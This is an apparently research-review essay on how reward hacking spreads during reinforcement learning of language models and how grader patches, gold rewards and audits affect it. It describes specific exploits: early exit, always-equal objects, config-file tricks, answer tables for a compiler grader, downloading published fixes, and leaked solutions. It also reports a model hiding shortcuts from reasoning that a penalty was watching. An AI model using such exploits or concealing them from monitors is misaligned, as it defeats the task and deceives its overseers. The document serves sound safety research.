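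In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) defend a more general form of policy selection, in which training favors patterns of thought that lead to well-rewarded behavior. A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, acknowledges that the model leaves out more concrete ways motivations can arise.

Improvement in the policies probably matters more the longer an exploit stays rare. In Krishnamurthy and colleagues' runs, the model learned which method to use within about 40 steps, while the methods kept improving long afterward. Treating the policies as fixed is a reasonable approximation over a takeover that short. It is less safe for an exploit that stays rare for hundreds of steps, because the honest policy can improve in the meantime, as it probably did in Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic runs.

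## Changing the reward in mid-training: rerouting and relapse

Almost every run so far used the same grader from start to finish. In practice, developers patch an environment once they notice an exploit. If the patch reverses the reward gap, the simple models predict that the exploit rate will fall along the same curve it rose on, and that climbing back will take as long as the fall did. An experiment from June 2026 allows a test of these predictions. The experimenters trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, an open coding model, with GRPO and changed the grader after the model had learned to exploit it.

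The training reward was the fraction of a weak set of tests that a program passed, and a stricter set supplied the gold score. Three families of exploit could get past the weak tests: early exit, the always-equal object and the configuration file from MacDiarmid and colleagues' experiments. A response counted as a hack if it scored at least 0.8 on the weak tests and below 0.1 on the strict ones. Sustained hacking began at the first of two consecutive evaluations in which at least 25% of responses were hacks.

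### What changed before hacking became common

Sustained hacking began at about step 164, but the experimenters found signs of it much earlier. At each checkpoint they showed the model a fixed set of programming problems, each with a program that exploited the weak tests. They asked the model whether the program was correct, whether a limited set of tests would accept it, and whether there was a concrete mechanism by which it could pass such tests and still fail the task. Two other language models scored the answers. The knowledge score below is the share of these programs for which the model answered all three questions well.

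| Event | Step |
| --- | --- |
| Model often judges correctness well | 27 |
| Model often predicts what weak tests accept | 47 |
| Gold score peaks at 0.49 | about 100 |
| Model often explains how an exploit works | 103 |
| Knowledge score reaches 0.35 | 124 |
| Sustained hacking begins | 164 |

("Often" means that the measure for that question crossed 0.25.)

The gold score started to fall about 60 steps before sustained hacking and ended at 0.12. During those 60 steps, the model wrote more and more programs that passed the weak tests but only some of the strict ones. These programs replaced full solutions first, and outright hacks came later. *SimHack* describes a similar starting point in an environment where a program could earn full reward by passing only the examples printed in the prompt. Early on, most programs that passed only the examples were honest but wrong attempts, and clear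 hard-coding was much rarer. Hard-coding eventually dominated.

A two-armed model can't represent this middle stage. If the tests are too weak to distinguish them, a program that handles only the tested cases earns the same reward as a full solution. Training then doesn't favor the full solution, and the language model can drift away from the task well before it learns a trick.

### Rerouting around a patch

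At about step 180, when 40% of responses were hacks, the experimenters made several copies of the model and continued training each with a different reward. In each of three copies, they blocked two exploit families and left a different one working. After 60 more steps, the working exploit's share of responses was 61% for the equality trick, 54% for the configuration file and 49% for early exit.

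In each copy, the surviving family accounted for 85% to 91% of all hacks. Total hacking was therefore between 54% and 72%, about the same as the 65% the model approached without a patch. Removing two of the three loopholes changed which exploit the model used but did little to reduce how often it hacked. Lyu and colleagues likewise delayed hacking by only 10 or 20 steps when they blocked a judge's most exposed loophole before training.

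A bandit with three exploit arms predicts this rerouting, because the surviving arm now earns far more than its former rivals. Population geneticists call the corresponding process adaptation from standing variation. When the environment changes, selection acts on variants the population already carries, so adaptation doesn't depend on a new mutation. According to *Soft sweeps* (2005), a weakly favored variant is much more likely to take over if it was already present before the change. One reason is that such a variant may exist in many copies, and only one copy's lineage has to survive. A single mutant with a 1% advantage will probably die out, but if 100 independent copies are present when the environment changes, at least one of their lineages survives about 87% of the time.

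*On the Unfounded Enthusiasm for Soft Selective Sweeps III* argues that geneticists invoke such sweeps too readily, and stresses that the variant must already have been at an appreciable frequency before the change. The same condition applies to a patch. If all three tricks were in regular use at step 180, the third was already well established when the other two were blocked. A patch at step 100, before hacking was common, might have held it off for longer.

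The experimenters also asked the model about each exploit family separately. The model got better at explaining the surviving trick 12 to 17 steps before it started using that trick more, compared with about 40 steps in the original run.

### Gold reward and the return of the flawed one

The experimenters trained another copy on the gold score. Its hack rate fell from 40% to 6% within 20 steps and then to 3%, while full solutions recovered to nearly half of responses. When they restored the original flawed reward after 80 steps, hacking reached 25% within 22 steps, compared with 164 steps the first time. They conclude that training on the gold score suppressed the use of the exploits without removing what the model had learned about them.

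The relapse took far fewer steps than the 80 steps of gold training before it, although the two were predicted to take equally long. The simple models fit only the first part of the fall in hacking during gold training. If gold reward lowered hacking as fast as the flawed reward later raised it, the three growth rules would need 12 to 22 steps to take it from 40% to 6%, which is about right. But by step 80 the rate should have been about 0.01% under the replicator equation, 0.4% under group normalization and 0.9% under the plain gradient, whereas it stopped falling near 3%.

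Some of that 3% may not have been exploits. An honest attempt with a serious bug can pass most of a weak test set and fail nearly all of a strict one, and it would count as a hack under the experimenters' definition.

### How much of the relapse a 3% rate explains

An exploit at 3% has a large head start over one that the model has almost never produced, so the relapse might be fast even if growth depended only on the exploit's current rate. We should test this explanation before attributing the relapse to memory. The table below fits each growth rule to the relapse, in which the exploit went from 3% to 25% in 22 steps, and shows how long the exploit would take to reach 25% from lower rates.

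| Starting rate | Replicator | Group-normalized | Plain gradient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3% | 22 | 22 | 22 |
| 1% | 32 | 44 | 66 |
| 0.1% | 54 | 154 | 645 |
| 0.01% | 75 | 499 | 6,400 |

The first rise took 164 steps. That would require a starting rate of 0.09% under group normalization and 0.4% under the plain gradient, both of which are quite ordinary. Under the replicator equation it would require about 7 in a billion, and a run of this length would never sample an exploit that rare. So if either gradient rule is roughly right, a model with no memory at all could relapse this fast. (The same speeds also account for the rerouting. A family at only 1% would reach half of all responses in 42 to 70 steps.)

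How strongly the relapse suggests memory depends on the untrained model's rate of real exploits, with a higher rate being better evidence. If the rate was 1%, a rule without memory predicts that the first rise would take 32 to 66 steps. It actually took 164, which would mean that something sped up the relapse. If the rate was 0.01%, the gradient rules predict a first rise of 499 steps or more, and the relapse would look slow by comparison.

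Rates from similar environments are low. The untrained model in *Steering RL Training* started at 0.09%, though with a different loophole, and Golechha and colleagues never saw their original models use these three tricks without a description of them. Finding this model's rate still requires counting exploits in its own responses, sorted by family so that buggy programs do not inflate the total. The count after gold training needs the same sorting, because if only a third of the 3% were real exploits, the implied starting rates would fall to about 0.02% and 0.13%.

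The reward gap between exploits and honest solutions may also have differed between the two rises in hacking. Wu and Tang argue in *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) that hacking returns when honest solutions earn too little by comparison. After gold training, this model solved about half of its problems, probably more than at the outset, so exploits offered a smaller advantage. A rule fitted to the relapse would then understate how fast exploits could spread early on, and a model without memory would fit only if the true starting rate were even lower.

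*SimHack* gives another reason to be cautious about any single number. In its data, a model with a higher initial hacking rate could take longer to reach hacks in half of its rollouts, and changing the learning rate also changed how long this took.

### Starting both clocks at the same rate

The comparison of 22 steps with 164 includes the long stretch of the first run in which hacks were very rare. Timing both rises from the same rate would be fairer. In the first run, hacking rose over the last 60 of about 200 steps, so the rise began around step 140 and reached 25% about 24 steps later. If the rate at step 140 was near 3%, the relapse was hardly faster than the same part of the first rise.

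The forecasting results are consistent with this. To forecast hacking, the experimenters sorted 200 checkpoints from before sustained hacking by current hack rate and knowledge score. Checkpoints with a hack rate below 5% but a high knowledge score averaged a 37% hack rate 20 steps later. The relapse was no faster, rising from 3% to 25% in 22 steps.

This still doesn't establish what caused both rises, because rate and knowledge rose together in the first run. The sorted checkpoints suggest that knowledge has some independent effect.

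| Current hack rate | Hack rate 20 steps later: low knowledge | Medium | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lowest group (below 5%) | 5% | 18% | 37% |
| Middle group | 12% | 31% | 56% |
| Highest group (15% to 30%) | 25% | 48% | 63% |

The first row is weak evidence, since "below 5%" covers both 4% and 0.01%, and the checkpoints with high knowledge scores may just be the ones closer to 4%. In the last row, the current rates differ by at most a factor of two, but the later rates differ by more than that. A rule based only on the current rate does not easily produce such a gap. However, some of the low-scoring checkpoints in that row may have been taken during brief spikes in noisy runs, and their rates would have fallen back anyway.

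### A fresh model at 3%

The experiment lacks a control model that hacks at 3% but was never trained on the flawed reward. The experimenters could fine-tune the untrained model on a few examples of each exploit until 3% of its responses were hacks, then train it on the flawed reward. If it took about 22 steps to reach 25%, the 3% starting rate would explain the speed of the relapse. If it took 60 or 100 steps, the relapsing model must have kept something that its behavior did not show.

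Fine-tuning the seeded control model on exploits may also teach it how they work, so the experimenters should ask it the three questions as well. The control should also be about as good at the honest task as the relapsing model was, which might require training it on gold reward first. A simpler check would be to extend the gold phase from 80 steps to 300. If the hack rate stays near 3% but the relapse slows, something other than the hack rate was fading during the gold phase.

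*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) varied the length of the first phase in this way, but used supervised fine-tuning and measured a different behavior, the share of safe answers to malicious requests. After training in one direction, reversing the training data quickly returned the share to its baseline, however long the first phase had lasted. This may be largely because supervised updates shrink on examples the model already fits, so a longer first phase adds little to the log-odds. The reversed data then produces full-strength updates because the model does not have to produce the rare answers itself, as it would in reinforcement learning.

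The effect in that study also pulls the model back toward its state before fine-tuning. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B was mostly honest in that state, so a similar pull would have helped the gold reward and slowed the relapse.

*Facilitated Variation* (Parter, Kashtan and Alon, 2008) reports a version of the missing control, run in simulated evolution. The researchers evolved small logic circuits to compute a target function of four inputs. The target stayed fixed for some populations, and for others it changed every 20 generations to a related function, for example by swapping one "these two inputs differ" for "these two inputs match". When both kinds of population were adapted to the same target, the researchers switched it.

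The populations with a changing past often adapted within a single generation, usually through one or two mutations. The fixed-target populations took about a dozen times as many generations, even though both had started out performing the same function. Counting current behaviors would not reveal this memory of earlier targets, because it lay in which circuits were one mutation away. In the populations with a changing past, a few positions in the genome had become switches between old solutions, so the circuits one mutation away included good ones for earlier targets. On randomly chosen targets, these populations were as slow as the others or slower.

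A language model could similarly store an old exploit so that a small change to its parameters turns the whole behavior back on. But the circuits needed a few thousand generations of switching to become that adaptable, and the coding model went through a single switch of 80 steps. Gold training more likely left most of the exploit's machinery intact than built a way to switch it back on.

*SimHack* includes a modest form of memory as well. It is a simulator that learns from recorded training runs and then predicts the hacking onset of new ones. Its median prediction was off by 11.3% on average for unseen training settings, against 23.5% for an estimate from five real runs of each setting. For every prompt, it tracks how far training has moved the log-odds of correct and hacking responses from their starting values. If Δ is this offset, each update is roughly

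AΔ + b,

smoothed over recent steps, where A and b depend on the latest batch of rollouts. Because of the first term, two models that both hack at 3% can grow at different speeds if one started there and the other started at 0.1%. The simulator has no variable for what a model knows about its grader. Fitting it to runs in which the reward changes would show whether the offsets alone can predict a relapse.

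### Knowledge that outlasts the behavior

Gold reward cut hacking from 40% to 3%, but the knowledge score stayed near 0.73. This is not very surprising, because gold training grades programs and never grades answers to questions about weak tests. Once the model stops writing exploits, little in the training affects whether it can explain one.

The score therefore predicts hacking only while the loophole is rewarded. In the original run, a score of about 0.55 meant that sustained hacking was no more than about 20 steps away. Under gold reward, the score stayed above that level for 80 steps while hacking remained rare. A developer who has patched a grader could still use the score to judge how much would go wrong if a similar flaw reappeared.

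Some evidence suggests that this knowledge contributes to hacking rather than merely accompanying it. The experimenters found directions in the model's internal activations for each of the three kinds of answer. Removing all three directions lowered the hack rate by 26 percentage points, while accuracy on ordinary coding fell only from 61% to 59%. It also increased ordinary failures under the weak tests, so the intervention did not turn hacks into honest solutions.

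But a model can know about exploits and rarely use them. After Golechha and colleagues trained models on documents describing the three tricks, the models mentioned them in 25% to 30% of answers to general questions about reward hacking, compared with 0% to 7% before. They still hacked very rarely without hints, and the GPT-OSS models never learned to hack from the documents alone. Knowing about an exploit may make it easier to pick up once training has rewarded it a few times, but something else must lead the model to those first rewarded attempts.

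One copy of the coding model did lose the knowledge. After the experimenters replaced its reward with random numbers, its knowledge score fell over 70 steps from 0.74 to about 0.15, the level of an honest model. Hacks fell from 40% of its responses at the switch to between 4% and 7%. This drop is a problem for the simple models, in which an exploit that earns the same as everything else should on average keep its rate.

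Group normalization may be partly responsible. It scales random rewards up to the same size as meaningful ones, so the model keeps receiving full-strength updates in arbitrary directions, which could damage a behavior that depends on exact code. If the run used a KL penalty, the penalty would also pull the model back toward its original state when no consistent reward opposed it.

### Selection that keeps reversing

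In nature the environment often switches back, and populations can retain variants that become useful again when it does. Bergland, Behrman and colleagues (2014), in *Genomic Evidence of Rapid and Stable Adaptive Oscillations over Seasonal Time Scales*, sampled fruit flies from one Pennsylvania orchard in spring and fall for three years. They identified about 1,750 sites in the genome where the frequency of a variant changed by roughly 20% between the seasons, and estimated the strength of selection at each site as 5% to 50% per generation. Up to 30% of the sites may be false positives at the cutoff they used. *Broad geographic sampling reveals the shared basis and environmental correlates* later found parallel seasonal shifts among 20 populations in North America and Europe, and the weather in the weeks before sampling predicted the direction of the shifts.

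The losing variant survives, even though selection this strong might be expected to eliminate it within a few years. One explanation is that flies carry two copies of each gene, and a fly with one copy of each variant can do best when averaged over the seasons. Rollouts have no such pairing, but a rare exploit is protected in the way a rare recessive gene is, because under the plain gradient, training pushes it down more slowly as it becomes rarer.

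*Fixation in finite populations evolving in fluctuating environments* (Ashcroft, Altrock and Galla, 2014) shows that when conditions switch between two states, a mutant can be more likely to take over than it would be in either state alone. A reward that is flawed only part of the time is therefore not necessarily safer than its average suggests.

### How sudden an onset looks

The coding model's hack rate stayed low for 140 steps, then rose to near the ceiling over the next 60. The change was already well under way by step 124 when measured by the gold score or the knowledge score, so part of the abruptness comes from the choice of metric.

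The measured delay also depends on the threshold for onset. This experiment's threshold is a 25% hack rate at two evaluations in a row, *SimHack* uses the first step with a 50% rate, and Lyu and colleagues use a rise of five percentage points. Wong and colleagues mostly ask whether exploits outnumber correct solutions, so their result also depends on how well the model solves the task honestly. Developers should be wary of comparing delays across these studies.

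A long rise in exploitation can go unnoticed even in a simple count of exploits. EleutherAI fine-tuned GPT-OSS 20B on coding exploits and measured how often it used other types of exploit at successive checkpoints.

| Checkpoint | Exploit rate | Chance of seeing one in 100 responses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.03% | 3% |
| 15 | 0.45% | 36% |
| 25 | 1.1% | 67% |
| 44 | 6.6% | over 99% |
| 76 | 35% | over 99% |
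| 228 | 61% | over 99% |

On an ordinary plot, almost nothing happens before checkpoint 25, yet by then the rate has grown nearly 40-fold. On a logarithmic scale the rise starts at the beginning. (These rates come from supervised fine-tuning, so they do not favor any of the three growth rules.)

EleutherAI also tried to use importance sampling to estimate exploit rates too low to measure by counting. They began the model's reasoning with a few words that tended to lead to an exploit, recorded how often one followed, and weighted each exploit by how likely the model was to write those words itself. At the first checkpoint the estimate was 3 in a billion, about 100,000 times too low. An estimate that far off would be useless for the memory test, because an ordinary starting rate could be mistaken for the tiny one that the replicator equation requires.

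The trend in the estimates was more useful. Measured over the first few checkpoints, it perfectly separated the exploit types that would later exceed a 10% rate from those that would not. EleutherAI cautions that the task was too easy, because it mostly required distinguishing a model trained on exploits from models trained on other data.

The estimates were low because the researchers' opening words steered the model toward deliberate cheating, but early exploits mostly looked accidental. At checkpoint 15, 62.5% of the exploits followed reasoning that contained no word such as "cheat" or "bypass". By checkpoint 44, 16.7% did. The experimenters who switched rewards saw a related shift in their model's reasoning about a fixed set of hacks. At step 40 the reasoning justified 82% of them as correct solutions, and by step 200 it identified 74% of them as failing the task.

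An exploit's rate may therefore combine two behaviors, an accident that was present from the start and a strategy that developed later. If so, the accident's starting rate is little help in predicting when the strategy will take over. The knowledge score is also a less reliable warning when it is based on the first skill to appear, recognizing an incorrect program. Honest coding practice would probably teach that skill too, so the 137 steps between it and sustained hacking overstate how early a developer could have known. Explaining an exploit is more specific to hacking, and that skill appeared about 60 steps before sustained hacking.

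## Patching after every exploit: an experiment and recent training runs

The coding model in the June 2026 experiment had to adapt to only one patch. In a long training run, developers fix loopholes as they find them, so the reward can change dozens of times. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) studied an extreme case in which new patches could arrive after every training step.

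Their testbed, SocioHack, contains 72 simulated rule systems. For 32 of them, the researchers took a real regulation, such as the rules on drug patents, removed the amendments that had closed its loopholes, and kept those amendments as an answer key. Another 20 are realistic institutions with planted loopholes, and the last 20 place the same loopholes in invented worlds. Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model, reads the rules and the scoring criteria and writes a plan for earning a high score. Nobody tells it to look for loopholes. It writes six plans per step, and a normal run lasts ten steps. When a plan exploits a loophole, a second model, Gemini-3-flash, writes a rule that closes it, and the rule is added to the prompt for the next step.

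### A reward for beating the record

A plan that breaks one of the accumulated patches, or that is malformed, earns nothing. Any other plan earns

η + q.

Here q is the plan's rank among the valid plans in its group, scaled from 0 to 1. η is 1 if the plan's score beats the best score from all earlier steps and 0.5 otherwise. Training uses Dr. GRPO, so a plan's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward.

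Suppose two of the six plans break a patch and the ranks of the other four are evenly spaced. If the best plan sets a record, it earns 2, an advantage of 1.25. If it falls short of the record, it earns 1.5, an advantage of 0.83. The half credit therefore lets the model keep searching after scores have peaked. If only record-breaking plans earned a reward, every group would score zero at that point and the model would stop learning.

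When Liu and colleagues made the penalties in the scoring criteria up to 20 times larger, the model found its first successful loophole later but still found most of the historical ones. Ranking also helps to explain this result, because a larger penalty affects a rank-based reward only if it changes the order of the plans or stops one from setting a record.

### Learning from loopholes that no longer work

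After ten steps, the trained model's plans had matched 61.25% of the historical amendments. The same number of plans sampled from the untrained model, all at once and without patches, matched 53.75%. Training also did better on the planted loopholes in realistic institutions (51.95% against 44.15%), but one-shot sampling did better in the invented worlds (60.60% against 52.10%).

An untrained copy that wrote plans step by step and saw its own growing list of patches is a more informative comparison. It matched only 42.81% of the historical amendments. If a patch works, training rewards a loophole in at most one step, so no single loophole can spread through repeated reward. The 18-point gain must then come from something the plans have in common. That could be a general skill at finding loopholes, or just practice at writing valid plans under a long list of rules. Training on the historical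 systems also helped with the planted loopholes, where the best checkpoint beat models trained directly on those loopholes by more than 15 points.

These percentages don't measure the number of separate discoveries, because one plan can match several amendments. A plan for cheap air travel matched nine of ten because it combined hidden-city tickets, carry-on luggage, fuel surcharges and several other tricks in one paragraph.

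The rewards also come from a simulator, so the policy model could learn to exploit the simulator instead of the rules. Gemini-3-flash turns each plan into a list of actions, estimates their consequences and calculates the score. Human annotators accepted its interpretation of the actions in 89.8% of their judgments. Liu and colleagues also asked the policy model which of two plans the simulator would score higher, and it was right only 53.7% of the time. They take this as evidence that the policy model was not simply exploiting the simulator's scoring. The test is weak, because training can push a model toward a grader's quirks without making it able to predict the grader's scores.

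### One hundred steps of patching

Liu and colleagues extended training to 100 steps in five historical systems.

| Rule system | Step with the highest score | Loopholes found | Patches accumulated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Airline tickets | 0 | 65 | 54 |
| Credit cards | 1 | 32 | 32 |
| Drug patents | 12 | 64 | 58 |
| NBA salary cap | 36 | 12 | 12 |
| Government procurement | 50 | 46 | 42 |

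In three of the five systems, the highest score came within the first 12 steps, but the model kept finding loopholes throughout. Later plans often used the same mechanism but described it in wording that sounded more compliant. According to Liu and colleagues, this happened because many patches restricted the visible way of scoring points without fixing the mechanism behind it. The 219 loopholes in the table may therefore come from far fewer underlying flaws.

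The loopholes' success rate fell. At the last step, the pass rate was zero in four systems and 17%, or one plan in six, in the airline system. If "pass" means that a plan respected every patch, most attempts failed at that step. But the sample is small, and zero passes in 24 plans is compatible with an average pass rate of up to about 12%.

The runs provide little evidence about delay, because the best airline plan was in the first batch, before any training, and the paper does not plot how often each mechanism appeared.

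### Patching a variant or its mechanism

A variant is one form of an exploit, and the exploit's mechanism is the flaw that all its forms use. A calculation with the plain gradient rule shows how much the difference between variant and mechanism matters.

Suppose a family has 50 equally common variants and together they make up 0.1% of rollouts at the start. A working variant always earns the reward, a patched one never does, and honest attempts succeed 20% of the time. Rewarding any variant makes the whole family more likely, but the model does not learn which variants still work. If s is the share of variants that still work, the family's rate p follows

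dp/dt = 2(s − 0.2) p²(1 − p)².

The table shows what happens when a developer patches one variant at regular intervals. Times use the same units as the table of growth rules.

| Time between patches | Family reaches 50% | Patches by then | Climb from 10% to 90% | Climb ÷ wait |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No patches | 633 | 0 | 17 | 0.03 |
| 100 | 683 | 6 | 20 | 0.03 |
| 50 | 773 | 15 | 27 | 0.03 |
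| 35 | 931 | 26 | 48 | 0.05 |
| 30 | never (peaks at 4%) | – | – | – |

No variant exceeds 2% of rollouts, so a developer who tracked each one separately would not see the takeover. Yet with a patch every 50 units, the family of variants reaches half of all rollouts only 22% later than with no patches. Patching lengthens the family's rise by a larger factor than the wait before it, so the takeover is slightly less abrupt, but the rise is still short.

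The outcome is very sensitive to the pace of patching. With one patch every 35 units the family takes over, but with one every 30 it peaks at 4% and then declines. The family stops growing once the share of working variants falls to the honest success rate, which takes 40 patches here, so the outcome depends on whether the family has already grown large by then. If honest attempts succeeded half the time, 25 patches would be enough, so fewer variant patches are needed when the model is good at its task.

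A patch to the mechanism immediately sets s to zero. Even if the family already makes up half of all rollouts, its rate then falls to 10% in about 33 units and to 1% in about 270.

Real models are likely to cope with variant patches better than this one does. The coding model that lost two of its three tricks moved to the third within 60 steps, and switching like this keeps s high. SocioHack lists the closed loopholes in the prompt, so its model can avoid them without trial and error. But a family in which learning one variant helps less with the others would grow more slowly than in the table.

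### Fixes during and before large training runs

Developers of large models face the same choice between patching variants and patching mechanisms. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) describe training a 120-billion-parameter model to work as a team of agents in 147 environments. During the run they merged 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories. Many addressed crashes, broken tasks or grading errors rather than reward hacking. The most widespread exploitable flaw, found in 60 environments, was feedback that revealed part of the reference answer, such as the names of hidden tests.

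When developers closed one route to an exploit, agents often found another. In one set of software tasks, the agents could find the published fix in the project's version history. After the developers removed it from the history, an audit found that agents in 24 of 66 sessions had still gained access to a published solution by downloading the project or the fix from GitHub. Those sessions averaged a reward of 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the others.

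In another environment, the agents had to write a C compiler, which was graded on programs they could see. To catch stored answers, the grader also used copies of those programs with new variable names and spacing. One agent built a table of answers that ignored names and spacing. The table matched all 518 altered programs and scored 1,247, while the best honest compiler scored 289. Deeper rewrites of the test programs made the table fail 98.6% of the time, but Zarov and colleagues regard only freshly generated programs as a complete fix. They advise removing the underlying property that makes an exploit possible instead of patching its symptoms.

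*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes an attempt to find exploits before training. An AI agent searched the coding environments for ways to cheat, starting from examples the developers had seen in early experiments. It found many exploits they did not know about. The developers patched these and reran the agent, repeating the process until it could not find a working exploit in any environment.

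The 50-variant calculation suggests why early patches help more. Forty patches before training would prevent the family from growing, but the same forty spread over 1,400 units would come too late, because the family takes over at 931. But the search helps only with exploits that the agent can find, so Xiaomi's developers also audited rollouts during training and gave confirmed cheating a reward of zero.

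In *MACO-RL* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), the researchers made fixes after training had started. They trained 27-billion-parameter Qwen models on a mixture of coding and office tasks. In one early run, the model used leaked solutions in 12.33% of its rollouts on a set of feature-writing tasks, and these made up 42.84% of the rollouts that earned any reward. By these figures, a rollout that used a leak was about 5.3 times as likely to earn a reward as one that did not. Training would have strongly reinforced the use of leaks, but the researchers removed the ones they had identified.

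In the same project, a lenient grader for office tasks also gave high scores to rollouts full of malformed tool calls. At step 93, one rollout earned full reward although the system had rejected 90 of its calls. Two steps later, every office rollout in the batch contained rejected calls. The reward collapsed three times, and each time the researchers restarted from an earlier checkpoint with a stricter setup.

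| Training resumed from | New safeguard | Next collapse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start | none | step 97 |
| Step 70 | 0.1 off the reward for each malformed call | step 146 |
| Step 130 | shorter responses and fewer turns | step 187 |
| Step 170 | the first malformed call ends the attempt with zero reward | none by step 270 |

Zhang and colleagues treat this as a grading weakness distinct from reward hacking, and the malformed calls may have been more a breakdown that the grading allowed than a strategy for earning reward. The sequence still resembles variant patching followed by a mechanism patch. The first two safeguards discouraged malformed calls or limited how many could accumulate, while the last removed any reward from a rollout that contained one. The researchers added the last safeguard to the others and did not test it alone, so it may not account for all of the improvement. The collapses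 came sooner after each successive start, at 97, 76 and 57 steps, perhaps because the later checkpoints already contained some of the habit.

### What the reports reveal about exploit curves

None of the three reports tracks an exploit from its first appearance to dominance. Zarov and colleagues give rates from individual audits, and Zhang and colleagues give one total for the leaks in an early run. The full course is missing partly because patching stops an exploit's rise before anyone can measure how far and how fast it would have gone.

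Audits can also make a gradual rise look abrupt. Zarov and colleagues audited every one to three days. The 24 downloads in 66 sessions could reflect a steady climb since the previous audit, or the agents could have switched as soon as the version history was gone. A single audit can't distinguish these explanations, which have very different implications for delay.

*MiMo-V2.6* comes closest to providing a curve of cheating over training. It plots the share of rollouts with confirmed cheating over the whole run, and the share stays below 2%, which is good evidence that the known kinds of cheating did not take over. But each step contained about 25,000 rollouts, so 2% would be about 500 per step. The plot also leaves out any cheating that the grader missed, which is the only kind that was still rewarded and so the only kind that training would have favored.

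Differences in batch size also make delays hard to compare across projects. An exploit with a 0.1% rate would appear about 25 times in one of Xiaomi's steps, but about once every 170 steps in SocioHack. Developers could make their runs much more useful for testing growth rules by publishing patch dates and the rate of each exploit variant at each step, including failed attempts.

How developers detect exploits can also distort the curve. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Google safety researchers Dragan and Popa (2026) describe a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The model discussed shortcuts less openly but took more of them without mentioning them. A developer who counted exploits by reading the reasoning could have mistaken this for a successful patch.
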